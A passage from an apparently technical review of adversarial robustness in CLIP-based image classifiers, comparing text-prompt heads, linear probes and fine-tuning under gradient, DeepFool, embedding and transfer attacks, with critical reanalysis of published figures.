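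Their search for prompts starts from "A photo of a" and repeatedly replaces one of the four words with a candidate that lowers the classification loss on batches of unperturbed ImageNet training images. The resulting prompts are often barely readable, such as "lovely picture show the". The team then averaged the text embeddings of many such prompts (186 for ViT-B/32). The learned-prompt head falls between text prompts and a linear probe because labelled images determine its weights, as they do for a probe, but each class vector must still be an average of text embeddings.

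The text-prompt head and the linear probe did about equally well on all six encoders when tested on 1,000 ImageNet validation images against an attacker with full access to the model and a budget of 8/255. The iterated attack in the table is the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. DeepFool looks for a nearby decision boundary, so its median perturbation estimates the median of r(x).

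| CLIP encoder | FGSM accuracy: hand-written | FGSM accuracy: learned | Iterated attack: both heads | DeepFool median: hand-written | DeepFool median: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 0% | 0.05/255 | 0.05/255 |
| ResNet-101 | 8.6% | 8.0% | 0% | 0.08/255 | 0.08/255 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 12.2% | 11.7% | 0% | 0.08/255 | 0.10/255 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 14.6% | 15.1% | 0% | 0.13/255 | 0.13/255 |
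| ViT-B/32 | 10.2% | 10.1% | 0% | 0.20/255 | 0.23/255 |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0% | 0.23/255 | 0.26/255 |

The accuracies at 8/255 are not very informative by themselves, because the budget is more than 30 times the median perturbation that DeepFool needed and both heads were bound to fail. The iterated attack left no images correctly classified, so the few that remained correct under FGSM probably did so because its single large step overshot.

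The medians are more useful. Learned prompts have an equal or slightly higher median on every encoder, but the difference is never more than one unit in the last digit that Wang and colleagues published (the table converts their figures to units of 1/255). The medians also cover all the test images, and learned prompts were a little more accurate before the attack (65.2% against 63.4% for ViT-B/32 on the full ImageNet validation set). Attacks that only query the model, without access to its gradients, showed no consistent pattern. In one, learned prompts raised robust accuracy from 41.0% to 43.7% on ViT-B/32 but lowered it from 42.8% to 40.3% on ViT-B/16.

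Wang and colleagues conclude that the image encoder determines the outcome and that optimizing prompts has limited impact. That is a fair reading of their results, but the results don't rule out a better head, because their search used only clean images and could choose only among vectors that the text encoder can produce.

Rewording the prompts by hand is unlikely to do better. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, Fort found that an attack on text-prompt CLIP typically took fewer than 100 gradient steps. The altered images also matched related descriptions of the target class. One would expect this if phrases with similar meanings have similar text embeddings, because the differences d then point in similar directions.

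DeepFool's results for the ViT-B/16 encoder on CIFAR-10 seem to contradict this, mostly because the attack worked less well on learned prompts than on hand-written ones. Its median perturbation was 0.0020 (about 0.5/255) for hand-written prompts and 0.0030 (about 0.8/255) for learned ones, a difference of 50%, whereas the iterated attack had a median of 0.002 for both. Every attack gives only an upper bound on r(x), so the lower figure is the better estimate.

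### RoZ's linear probes use other encoders

RoZ's linear probes on CIFAR-10 do not supply the missing comparison with text prompts. The ViT-B/32 probe kept 9.4% accuracy under DeepFool at 8/255, while text-prompt CLIP with the same architecture kept 0.25%, but the probe used a "standard" encoder trained on ImageNet labels rather than on CLIP's image–text pairs.

The ImageNet results suggest that the encoder accounts for most of that gap. DeepFool's median perturbation for the standard ViT-B/32 was 0.0049 (about 1.2/255), roughly six times that for CLIP with hand-written prompts. For ResNet-50, the ratio was about ten. These ratios don't isolate the encoder either, because each standard model also has its own head, but they are far larger than any difference between the two sets of prompts.

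Another CIFAR-10 probe, the standard ViT-B/16, kept 91.1% accuracy under the iterated gradient attack but 0% under DeepFool at the same budget of 8/255. DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.0026, about 0.7/255, so at least half the images have an adversarial version well within the budget. The iterated attack therefore greatly overestimated the probe's robustness. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. A very confident head with vanishing cross-entropy gradients would produce this pattern, but so would a bug in the iterated attack.

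### Text prompts against a linear probe on CLIP

It is hard to find a direct comparison of text prompts and a linear probe on the same CLIP checkpoint, with a strong attack aimed at each. *Robust CLIP* attacks the text-prompt classifier, while *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* addresses a different question by comparing fine-tuning strategies.

The closest experiment is by Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*. Their attack does not use the head. It changes the image to minimize the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the original one, without targeting any class. They ran it for 20 steps with a large perturbation budget of 16/255.

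An attacker who has the encoder's weights but has never seen the class names can make a text-prompt head misclassify almost every image by moving the embedding far enough. On Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the attack left OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with 1.7% accuracy and ViT-L/14 with 7.0%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it left them with 0.5% and 3.3%.

Inkawhich and colleagues also trained two other heads on frozen encoders for the Pets task. One was a linear probe, fitted by logistic regression. The other was a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images with the closest embeddings. They plot only confidence scores for the CLIP encoder, a ViT-L/14, but list accuracies for two other encoders, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SWAG, which learned from weakly labelled images.

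These tests used adversarial images created on other models, and both heads classified the same images. With images made on two CLIP encoders, accuracy on DINOv2 was 38.1% for the linear probe and 41.0% for nearest neighbours. On SWAG it was 11.0% and 11.6%. Across five combinations of source models, tested on both DINOv2 and SWAG, the two heads never differed by more than 2.9 percentage points. Accuracy varied far more with the choice of source models, from 2.5% to 70.3% for the linear probe on DINOv2.

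The two heads differed more in how well their confidence scores separated clean images from attacked ones. Inkawhich and colleagues measured this separation on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the first set of images on DINOv2, the linear probe scored 95.8 and nearest neighbours 72.3. The choice of head may therefore affect how well a system can detect attacked images, even when it barely affects the system's error rate.

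The similar accuracies don't prove that the choice of head doesn't matter. Both heads received the same images, and the attack didn't use either head's weights. An attack adapted to each head could exploit weaknesses that this one missed. The budget was also so large that it may have hidden differences that would show up at 0.25/255, and neither head used text prompts.

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. J(x)ᵀd is the gradient of a margin, so one backward pass through the encoder per rival class gives the first-order estimate of r(x) for either head, and an iterated attack can check the result. Until someone publishes it, the best guess is that switching from text prompts to a probe raises or lowers robustness modestly. On ViT-B/32 with text prompts, the median smallest adversarial perturbation is at most about 0.2/255, based on DeepFool. With a probe, that median would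 have to be about five times larger for even half the images to be robust at 1/255, and none of the comparisons between heads on one encoder shows a gain near that size.

### The same kind of head on different frozen encoders

If robustness depends more on the encoder than on the head, probes of the same kind should differ in robustness when their encoders were trained differently. Experiments by Çağatan and colleagues test this, though without CLIP, on eight ResNet-50 encoders. Seven were trained on unlabelled images (self-supervised learning), for example by learning to give similar embeddings to two altered views of the same image. The eighth was trained on ImageNet labels.

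Among the self-supervised encoders, clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. On ImageNet, with a linear head on each frozen encoder, MoCoV3 scored 74.6% on clean images and averaged 40.5% under attack. SwAV scored slightly higher on clean images, at 75.3%, but averaged 32.6% under attack. The two classifiers have the same architecture and type of head, so they differ mainly in how their encoders were trained, though their heads also have different weights.

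On ImageNet, the supervised ResNet-50 scored 76.1% before the attacks and 34.5% under them. Its final layer was trained together with the encoder, so it isn't a true linear probe. On the other image-classification datasets, all eight models used probes trained on frozen features. Under attack, the average score on those datasets fell from 80.5% to 40.3% for MoCoV3 and from 74.6% to 31.2% for the supervised encoder.

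Changes within one family of encoders had an even larger effect. Under attack, the first version of MoCo lost 71% of its clean ImageNet score, the second 52% and the third 46%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the first improvement to a small non-linear network that the second version added on top of the encoder during pretraining.

These scores come from a much easier test than the one that produced CLIP's zeros. They average over many attacks, including universal perturbations, which must use one fixed pattern for every image. Under attacks tailored to each image, MoCoV3 lost 54% of its clean score and DINO, another self-supervised encoder, lost 64%. These losses also average over stronger and weaker attacks, so they don't show how many images would survive the best attack on each.

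## Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole encoder

Fine-tuning is the only one of the three ways to build a classifier on CLIP that changes the encoder and its Jacobian J(x). The new weights may make it easier or harder for an attacker to lower the margin.

Most of the direct evidence on CLIP comes from research on defences, where three teams also fine-tuned a copy of the model on ordinary images for comparison. The copies are called FT-Standard in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), FT-Clean in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024), and CLIP-FT in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025).

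All three teams trained the image encoder on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Text prompts still supply the class vectors, so the fine-tuned model can also classify images from other datasets. The first two teams used ViT-B/32. Xing's encoder is probably also ViT-B/32, because it scored 59.7% on clean ImageNet images before fine-tuning, close to the 59.2% that Yu's scored.

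### CLIP before and after fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet

The table shows accuracy in percent, with a budget of 1/255 for every attack. "Other datasets" is an average over 15 datasets in the first two studies and 16 in the third, and never includes Tiny-ImageNet. CW is an attack based on the Carlini–Wagner loss.

| Study and test | Tiny-ImageNet: original CLIP | Tiny-ImageNet: fine-tuned | Other datasets: original CLIP | Other datasets: fine-tuned |
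|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibo Wang and colleagues, clean | 56.0 | 58.6 | 60.2 | 54.5 |
| Sibo Wang and colleagues, PGD (10 steps) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 18.52 | 14.69 |
| Yu and colleagues, clean | 57.3 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 52.7 |
| Yu and colleagues, PGD (100 steps) | 0.88 | 13.55 | 5.17 | 6.62 |
| Yu and colleagues, AutoAttack | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Xing and colleagues, clean | 57.6 | 77.1 | 61.5 | 55.8 |
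| Xing and colleagues, PGD (10 steps) | 0.19 | 2.19 | 2.70 | 2.91 |
| Xing and colleagues, CW (10 steps) | 0.36 | 1.06 | 3.54 | 2.86 |

In all three studies, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet and lowered it by 6 to 12 percentage points on the other datasets. Robust accuracy under PGD differed between the studies. On Tiny-ImageNet, it stayed the same in one study, rose by 2 points in another and rose by almost 13 in the third. On the other datasets, it fell by about 4 points in the first study and rose slightly in the other two.

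Sibo Wang and colleagues' results are the least informative of the three. Their fine-tuning added only 2.6 points of clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about 20 in the other studies, so the encoder may have adapted very little. Both of their robust accuracies on Tiny-ImageNet are 0.39%, or one image in 256. Many of their other figures are also multiples of 1/256, so some of the test sets may have been small.

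Their PGD attack was also weak. It left the original CLIP with 18.5% accuracy on the other datasets, more than three times the figure in Yu's study for the same architecture and budget. Under AutoAttack, the original model's average accuracy over all 16 datasets fell from 17.38% to 1.74%. Their AutoAttack comparison leaves out the fine-tuned copy, so the 4-point drop under PGD may be due more to the weak attack than to fine-tuning.

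### A gain that disappears under AutoAttack

Yu's PGD result on Tiny-ImageNet looks like the best evidence that ordinary fine-tuning improves robustness. Higher clean accuracy explains only a small part of the gain in robust accuracy, because the attack success rate also fell, from 98.5% to 82.9%. If the images that CLIP newly classified correctly had been as easy to attack as the old ones, robust accuracy would have risen from 0.88% to only about 1.2%.

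Under AutoAttack at the same budget, the fine-tuned encoder's robust accuracy was 0.08%, compared with 0.02% for the original CLIP, and the attack's success rate was at least 99.9% for both. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning also appeared to raise robust accuracy under PGD, from 2.4% to 19.9%, but AutoAttack reduced the fine-tuned encoder's accuracy to 0.03%.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial images, and that version scored 51.6% on Tiny-ImageNet under PGD and 50.5% under AutoAttack, a much smaller drop. PGD therefore failed on the ordinary fine-tuned encoder in particular. Misleadingly weak gradients are a likely cause, since fine-tuning can greatly raise the margins on Tiny-ImageNet. PGD's step size was also as large as the whole perturbation budget, which left little room for small corrections.

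The two attacks used by Xing and colleagues show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. On Tiny-ImageNet, the fine-tuned encoder had a robust accuracy of 2.19% under PGD and 1.06% under CW. On the other datasets, it did slightly better than the original CLIP under PGD and slightly worse under CW. The attack success rate, calculated from average robust and clean accuracy, went from 95.6% before fine-tuning to 94.8% after it for PGD, and from 94.2% to 94.9% for CW. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so they don't indicate a real difference.

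These results don't rule out a small gain in robustness. Under AutoAttack, Yu's fine-tuned encoder averaged 0.26% accuracy on the other datasets, compared with 0.10% for the original. Most of the difference comes from three sets of everyday objects (STL-10, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256), where the fine-tuned encoder's accuracy was between 0.7% and 1.4%.

### Less sensitivity to random noise

Xing and colleagues did find one change in the encoder that points towards robustness. They added random noise n to clean images and measured how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

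τ = ‖g(x + n) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x)‖

A smaller τ means a less sensitive encoder. Fine-tuning on adversarial images lowered τ by orders of magnitude, and fine-tuning on clean images lowered it "to some extent".

Random noise is a poor stand-in for an attack, however. Suppose each pixel value changes by a random amount between −ε and ε. To first order, the typical change in the margin over one rival is

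ε · ‖J(x)ᵀd‖₂ / √3

where d is again the difference between the two class vectors and ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. For an attacker with the same budget, the change is ε · ‖J(x)ᵀd‖₁, which can be up to about 670 times as large for an image with 150,528 values.

A lower τ may also come from weaker responses to pixel directions that the attacker doesn't need. For example, an encoder might respond with strength 1 to one direction and 0.1 to each of 99 others. If fine-tuning halves only the 99 weak responses, the typical response to random noise falls by about 21%, but an attack along the strong direction is as effective as before.

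Even a real drop in sensitivity might not affect the results of attacks at 1/255. For text-prompt ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, the median of r(x), the smallest successful perturbation, is at most about 0.2/255. If the encoder's response were halved in every direction and the margins stayed the same, the median would still be at most about 0.4/255. The attacks on CLIP-FT show no clear benefit from the lower sensitivity, but they don't test whether r(x) grew within this range.

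### How robustness changes during training

The three CLIP studies compare the model only before and after fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li and colleagues tracked robustness throughout fine-tuning, but they used a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k (14 million labelled images in 21,843 categories), so their results are only indirect evidence about CLIP.

They trained 231 models with seven methods. Two were linear probing and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The other five change only a small number of parameters:

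- BitFit trains the bias terms and leaves all the other weights alone.
- LoRA adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each frozen weight matrix in the attention layers.
- Adapter and Compacter insert small trainable modules between the layers.
- (IA)³ learns factors that scale the activations up or down.

They ran the attacks on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256 (everyday objects), CUB-200 (bird species) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds). Each attack used 15 steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255 and a step size one quarter of the budget. Early in training, they attacked the model every 50 updates, because testing only after each pass through the data would have missed the fastest changes.

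On Caltech256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within the first 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues describe this pattern for full fine-tuning, BitFit, LoRA and Adapter, though robust accuracy fell slightly more slowly with the methods that work in or around the attention layers.

Part of the early rise comes from the model learning the task. The new head starts with random weights, so at first the model classifies only about one image in 256 correctly, even without an attack. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the random parameters adapting to the new dataset. A CLIP model that starts from text embeddings would skip most of this phase, since the original ViT-B/32 already scored 81.7% on clean Caltech-256 images in Yu's study.

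Clean accuracy can't explain the later fall in robustness. At step 400, clean accuracy was no higher than about 90%, so at least 28% of correctly classified images survived the attack. At the end of training, about 11% of correctly classified images survived, or about 10% of all images. Vanishing gradients are also an unlikely explanation, because they would make the model look more robust late in training, so the true fall may be larger than the measured one. Checking this would require AutoAttack.

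This suggests that a developer could keep some robustness by stopping early. The trade-off depends on the task. On Caltech256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, robustness dropped sharply as clean accuracy rose the last 10 points. On CIFAR-10, robustness changed little over the last 2 points of clean accuracy. Li and colleagues think the difference depends on how closely each task resembles the pretraining data. ImageNet-21k covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes, while CUB-200 requires telling 200 kinds of bird apart by finer details, which may be easier to disturb.

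### Linear probing and full fine-tuning compared

To compare methods throughout training, Li and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy. They kept those that no other checkpoint beat on both measures (the Pareto frontier) and calculated the area under that frontier. A larger area means better trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Average of seven methods | Best method |
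|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 | BitFit, 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | BitFit, 0.10 |
| Caltech256 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 | Compacter, 0.34 |
| CUB-200 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | Compacter, 0.15 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Compacter, 0.09 |

Linear probing and full fine-tuning were both below average on every dataset, though Adapter scored lower than both on Caltech256 (0.21) and CUB-200 (0.07). Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on all five datasets, usually by 0.01 or 0.02, so there is no sign that freezing the encoder protects it, at least by this measure.

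The areas increase with clean accuracy as well as robustness, so a method can gain area without making any image harder to attack. If both accuracies run from 0 to 1, the area also can't exceed the highest robust accuracy, yet BitFit has an area of 0.33 on Caltech256, where its robust accuracy reportedly peaked at about 25%. The plotted curves and the areas may use different runs or scales. Some percentages in the text are also swapped. Li and colleagues write that Compacter was 57.5% above average on Caltech256 and 24% above average on Stanford Dogs, but their areas give the reverse.

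The linear probe may also have had too little training. Its listed learning rate in these experiments is 0.00001 or lower, at least 50 times smaller than the rate the team chose for probes in separate experiments on distribution shift. But BitFit did well with listed rates that were just as low.

In those other experiments, the team trained on one style of picture, such as clip art or sketches, and tested on the others. Full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on the unfamiliar styles, at about 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, at about 61%. Wortsman and colleagues found the reverse when they adapted CLIP to ImageNet. Accuracy on unfamiliar styles levelled off during training and declined only slightly at the end, so the fall in adversarial robustness is a separate effect.

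### Why the toy model doesn't explain the fall

Li and colleagues also give a small mathematical model to explain why updating more weights should make a classifier more vulnerable. Each image has a label y, either +1 or −1, one robust feature x₁ that closely matches the label, and d fragile features. Each fragile feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η measures how informative the feature is.

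The pretrained classifier ignores x₁ and gives every fragile feature a weight of 1/d. Fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of these weights. The classifier then predicts the sign of the weighted sum. To reach 99% accuracy, the sum's mean (in the direction of the correct label) must be at least 2.33 times its standard deviation. Li and colleagues take the mean to be (d + k)η/d and the variance to be (d + k)/d², which gives

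η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

Full fine-tuning means k = d, so the bound falls to 2.33/√(2d), about 29% lower than without fine-tuning. They conclude that a fully fine-tuned model can reach 99% accuracy with individually weaker features, and that this makes the model easier to fool.

The variance is correct only if the k updated weights read k new features, independent of the old ones. In the model as defined, they act on features that the classifier already uses. Raising a feature's weight from 1/d to 2/d multiplies its contribution to the variance by four. The total variance is therefore (d + 3k)/d², and the condition becomes

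η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k)

At k = d, this is 2.33/√d, the same as with no fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which doubles the sum without changing its sign, so the classifier makes the same predictions on every image, attacked or not. Updating only some of the weights makes the condition slightly stricter, by up to 6% at k = d/3, because equally informative features are best averaged with equal weights.

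Suppose instead that the updated weights do read new features. The original bound then holds, but the effect on robustness depends on the attacker's budget. If an attacker can shift every feature by ε against the correct label, robust accuracy is

Φ( (η − ε) · √(d + k) )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.0233, the classifier has 99% clean accuracy before fine-tuning. At ε = 0.01, doubling the number of features raises robust accuracy from 91% to 97%. At ε = 0.03, it lowers robust accuracy from 25% to 17%. More features help while ε is smaller than η and hurt once it is larger. Fine-tuning can't change η, which is a property of the data.

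The toy model also gives x₁ a weight of zero both before and after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues explain their Caltech256 curve by saying that the network relies more on fragile features as training goes on, and the toy model cannot represent this. Their explanation may still be right, but the evidence for it is the measured curve. A better model would let weight move from x₁ to the fragile features.

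### Larger budgets

Yu's fine-tuned encoder appears at first to lose little accuracy as perturbations get stronger. On Tiny-ImageNet, it kept 13.55% accuracy under a PGD attack at 1/255 and averaged 12.44% over attacks at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. If that average includes the same 1/255 result, its accuracy at the two larger budgets averaged about 11.9%. The version trained on adversarial images fell much further, from 51.6% at 1/255 to an average of about 18% at the two larger budgets.

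Losing almost no accuracy when the budget grows this much is suspicious for an ordinary encoder. AutoAttack left 0.08% accuracy at 1/255, and true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so it is at most 0.08% at 2/255 and 4/255 too. Almost all of the measured 11.9% must come from images that had an adversarial version PGD failed to find.

The results of Xing and colleagues contain the same contradiction. On Tiny-ImageNet, their fine-tuned encoder kept 2.19% accuracy under PGD at both 1/255 and 4/255. But CW at 1/255 cut its accuracy to 1.06%, so 2.19% is at least twice the true figure. On CIFAR-10, it kept 2.75% under PGD at 4/255 but only 0.94% under CW at 1/255. At least part of the rise in their average over the other 16 datasets at 4/255, from 0.09% to 0.96% after fine-tuning, is therefore an artefact of the attack.

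Tests on a different task also found almost no robustness at 4/255. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used CLIP to judge which of two pictures looks more like a reference picture. The model picks the one whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the reference's embedding. The two candidates' embeddings therefore serve as class vectors, and an attacker who changes only the reference faces a linear head with two classes. The correct answers come from human judgments, and a random guess matches them half the time.

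The team fine-tuned three OpenCLIP encoders on NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments of image similarity, using LoRA and only clean images. They then attacked the reference image with 100 steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adapts its step size, with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| OpenCLIP encoder | Clean: no fine-tuning | Clean: LoRA | Under attack: no fine-tuning | Under attack: LoRA |
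|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning brought the models' choices much closer to people's, but the attack could still reverse nearly every correct choice. Croce and colleagues also attacked a LoRA-tuned version of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 that another team trained on the same dataset. It scored 93.9% on clean images and 0.1% under attack. LoRA changes the encoder's effective weights, so these results concern J(x) as well as the comparison between embeddings.

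Training a more complex head on a frozen encoder doesn't solve the problem either. When the team put a small multi-layer network (an MLP) on top of each encoder, ordinary CLIP remained less robust than adversarially fine-tuned encoders. They also tested a detector for sexual images built from a shallow trained head on CLIP's ViT-L/14. Its developers trained it on 240,000 examples, and it recognized 99.6% of the unsafe test images. An attack at 8/255 through both the encoder and the head reduced that to 0%, and an attacker who knew only the encoder reduced it to 28.2%.

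No gain from ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP has held up against a strong attack at 2/255 or more, and at 1/255 AutoAttack leaves at most about 1% of images correctly classified on a few datasets. The effect of fine-tuning below 1/255, where the original CLIP's median smallest perturbation lies, is unknown. Fine-tuning could double or halve r(x) there without visibly changing the results above. Testing this would require measuring r(x) for the same images before, during and after fine-tuning.

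## Whether an attack on one classifier works on the others

An attacker who has CLIP's public encoder but not the deployed probe or fine-tuned weights can still attempt a transfer attack. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studies this situation for vision transformers and assumes the attacker doesn't even know the deployed model's architecture.

To make the perturbation with the prompt attack, the attacker guesses the class names, builds a text-prompt head and uses PGD to push the margin over some rival class below zero. The embedding attack needs no class names or labels. It searches within the budget for an image z whose embedding is as far as possible from the original's, either by maximizing the distance ‖g(z) − g(x)‖ or by minimizing the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. The distance and its gradient are zero at the original image, so the attack has to start from a slightly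 different point, such as a random one.

### What the embedding attack does to an unknown head

Every head on a frozen encoder reads the same embedding, so moving the embedding far enough should disturb all of them. Suppose both embeddings have length one and c is their cosine similarity. Then

g(z) = c · g(x) + √(1 − c²) · q

where q is a vector of length one at right angles to g(x). For a head with no bias term, the margin over a rival becomes

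g(z)ᵀd = c · g(x)ᵀd + √(1 − c²) · qᵀd

where d is again the difference between the two class vectors. At c = 0, nothing of the original margin remains, and the label depends entirely on q. At c = −1, every margin changes sign, so any correct label becomes wrong. The attacker doesn't need to know d for either of these effects.

The attack can still fail to change the label. If c = 0.2 but q is at right angles to every d, all the margins only shrink to a fifth of their size. Heads with few classes leave many directions for q that have this effect. ViT-B/32's embedding has 512 dimensions, and a ten-class head ranks the classes using at most nine directions, so movement in the other 503 doesn't affect the ranking. Another weakness of the plain distance is that an attack can increase it by lengthening the embedding, which multiplies all the scores by the same factor.

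Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *VEAttack* that if the encoder's output moves by Δ in the chat system LLaVA, the output of the next, linear layer moves by at least σ·Δ, where σ is that layer's smallest singular value. They measured σ at about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The guarantee depends on the layer expanding each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 without losing any direction. A classifier head with fewer classes than embedding dimensions always loses some directions, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Even in LLaVA, the proof shows only that the language model's input changes, not that its answer does.

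### Reusing an attack on a frozen encoder

The embedding attack is very effective against CLIP's text-prompt head. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) minimized the cosine similarity after subtracting the average embedding, because some encoders' embeddings aren't centred on zero. Their attack ran for 50 steps with a pixel limit of 8/255 and a target distortion equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 2.55 brightness levels. It didn't use the prompts, yet it cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, from 55.95% to 0.03%. That is a success rate of more than 99.9%, though the budget was far larger than an attack on ordinary CLIP needs.

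An attack built for one task transfers less well to another. Pulfer and colleagues trained two heads on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S (not a CLIP model), one to classify photographs and one to label each pixel. The classifier was 96.3% accurate on clean images. An attack through its own head reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, while an attack through the pixel-labelling head reduced it to 40.6%. Embedding attacks reduced it to between 0.1% and 7.9%, depending on which of the encoder's outputs they disturbed.

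Mei and colleagues found a similar pattern with CLIP's ViT-L/14 inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, at a budget of 4/255:

| Attack crafted through | Captioning score | Question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5% |
| Captioning | 13.1 | 45.9% |
| Question answering | 58.5 | 25.3% |
| Vision encoder only | 7.1 | 38.4% |

For both tasks, the encoder-only attack did more damage than an attack made for the other task. For captioning, it was also more damaging than the attack that used the correct captions, though a stronger attack of that kind lowered the score to 3.1. A language model is much more complex than a linear head, so these results only suggest what would happen if someone reused a prompt attack on a probe.

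The attacker also has to disturb the output that the target model uses. A vision transformer produces one vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector, from which CLIP computes the image embedding. LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Attacking those at 2/255 reduced its captioning score to 10.8, while attacking only the summary vector left the score at 43.6. For a CLIP classifier, which uses the summary vector, that vector would be the sensible target.

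### What fine-tuning changes

Because full fine-tuning changes J(x), the pixel gradient that the attacker computed on the public model is no longer the deployed model's gradient. A first-order estimate shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker moves every pixel value by ε according to the sign of the public model's gradient. Let p be the share of the deployed model's gradient, measured by absolute value, that lies on pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. The helpful changes then lower the margin by p times the largest possible drop, and the unhelpful ones raise it by 1 − p times that amount. The reused attack therefore needs a budget of about

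r / (2p − 1)

where r is the budget that a direct attack on the deployed model would need against the same rival.

The median r measured with DeepFool for text-prompt ViT-B/32 is about 0.2/255. At that r, the reused attack needs 0.4/255 if p is 75% and 1/255 if p is 60%. Both are small, so the attack can still work after fine-tuning changes much of the gradient. At p = 51%, the reused attack needs 10/255, even though a direct attack needs only 0.2/255.

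A fine-tuned encoder is likely to have more in common with the original than an unrelated network does. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) found that adversarial images transferred better between networks linked by fine-tuning than between networks trained independently.

Pulfer and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning it takes to stop a reused attack. They adapted three encoders, DINOv2, MAE and MSN, to ImageNet, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Unlike CLIP, all three learned from images alone. The table shows accuracy under attack on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognized ImageNet classes. The attacker used only the original encoder, except in the "head" attack, which also used a classifier head trained on that encoder.

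| Encoder | Attack | Frozen encoder | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Embedding | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| DINOv2 | Head | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Embedding | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MAE | Head | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Embedding | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| MSN | Head | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

LoRA barely protected the models, while full fine-tuning stopped most of the attacks. The success rate after full fine-tuning was at most 7.6% for the embedding attack on DINOv2 and at most 24.3% for the head attack on MSN, because clean accuracy can't exceed 100%. The head attack did at least as well as the embedding attack on every adapted model, probably because it already used the right task. An attacker who guesses the wrong task would lose that advantage.

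These accuracies were measured under a reused attack, so they are weak evidence of robustness. In terms of the formula, full fine-tuning may have brought p close to 50% without increasing r.

### Attacks designed to survive fine-tuning

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, designed an attack to survive full fine-tuning. They noticed that fine-tuning changes a network's early layers less than its later ones, so their attack maximizes the first layer's activations instead of targeting the final embedding. A variant also uses random noise images, so that the perturbation depends less on the brightness and contrast of the pretraining images. The attack produces a single perturbation for all images, with a budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255.

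The table shows how the variant did against copies of five encoders that Ban and Dong fine-tuned on ten datasets, including ones of car models, pets, textures and house numbers. Their "attack success rate" is the error rate on all test images, so it includes images that the model got wrong before the attack. The last column corrects for this using average accuracies, assuming that the perturbation never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

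| Pretrained encoder | Error before attack | Error under attack | Success on initially correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Not given | 93.6% | Unknown |
| MoCo ResNet-50 (not CLIP) | Not given | 59.7% | Unknown |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 (not CLIP) | 13.6% | 77.8% | about 74% |
| SimCLR ResNet-101 (not CLIP) | 12.7% | 72.2% | about 68% |
| MAE ViT-B/16 (not CLIP) | 12.3% | 95.3% | about 95% |

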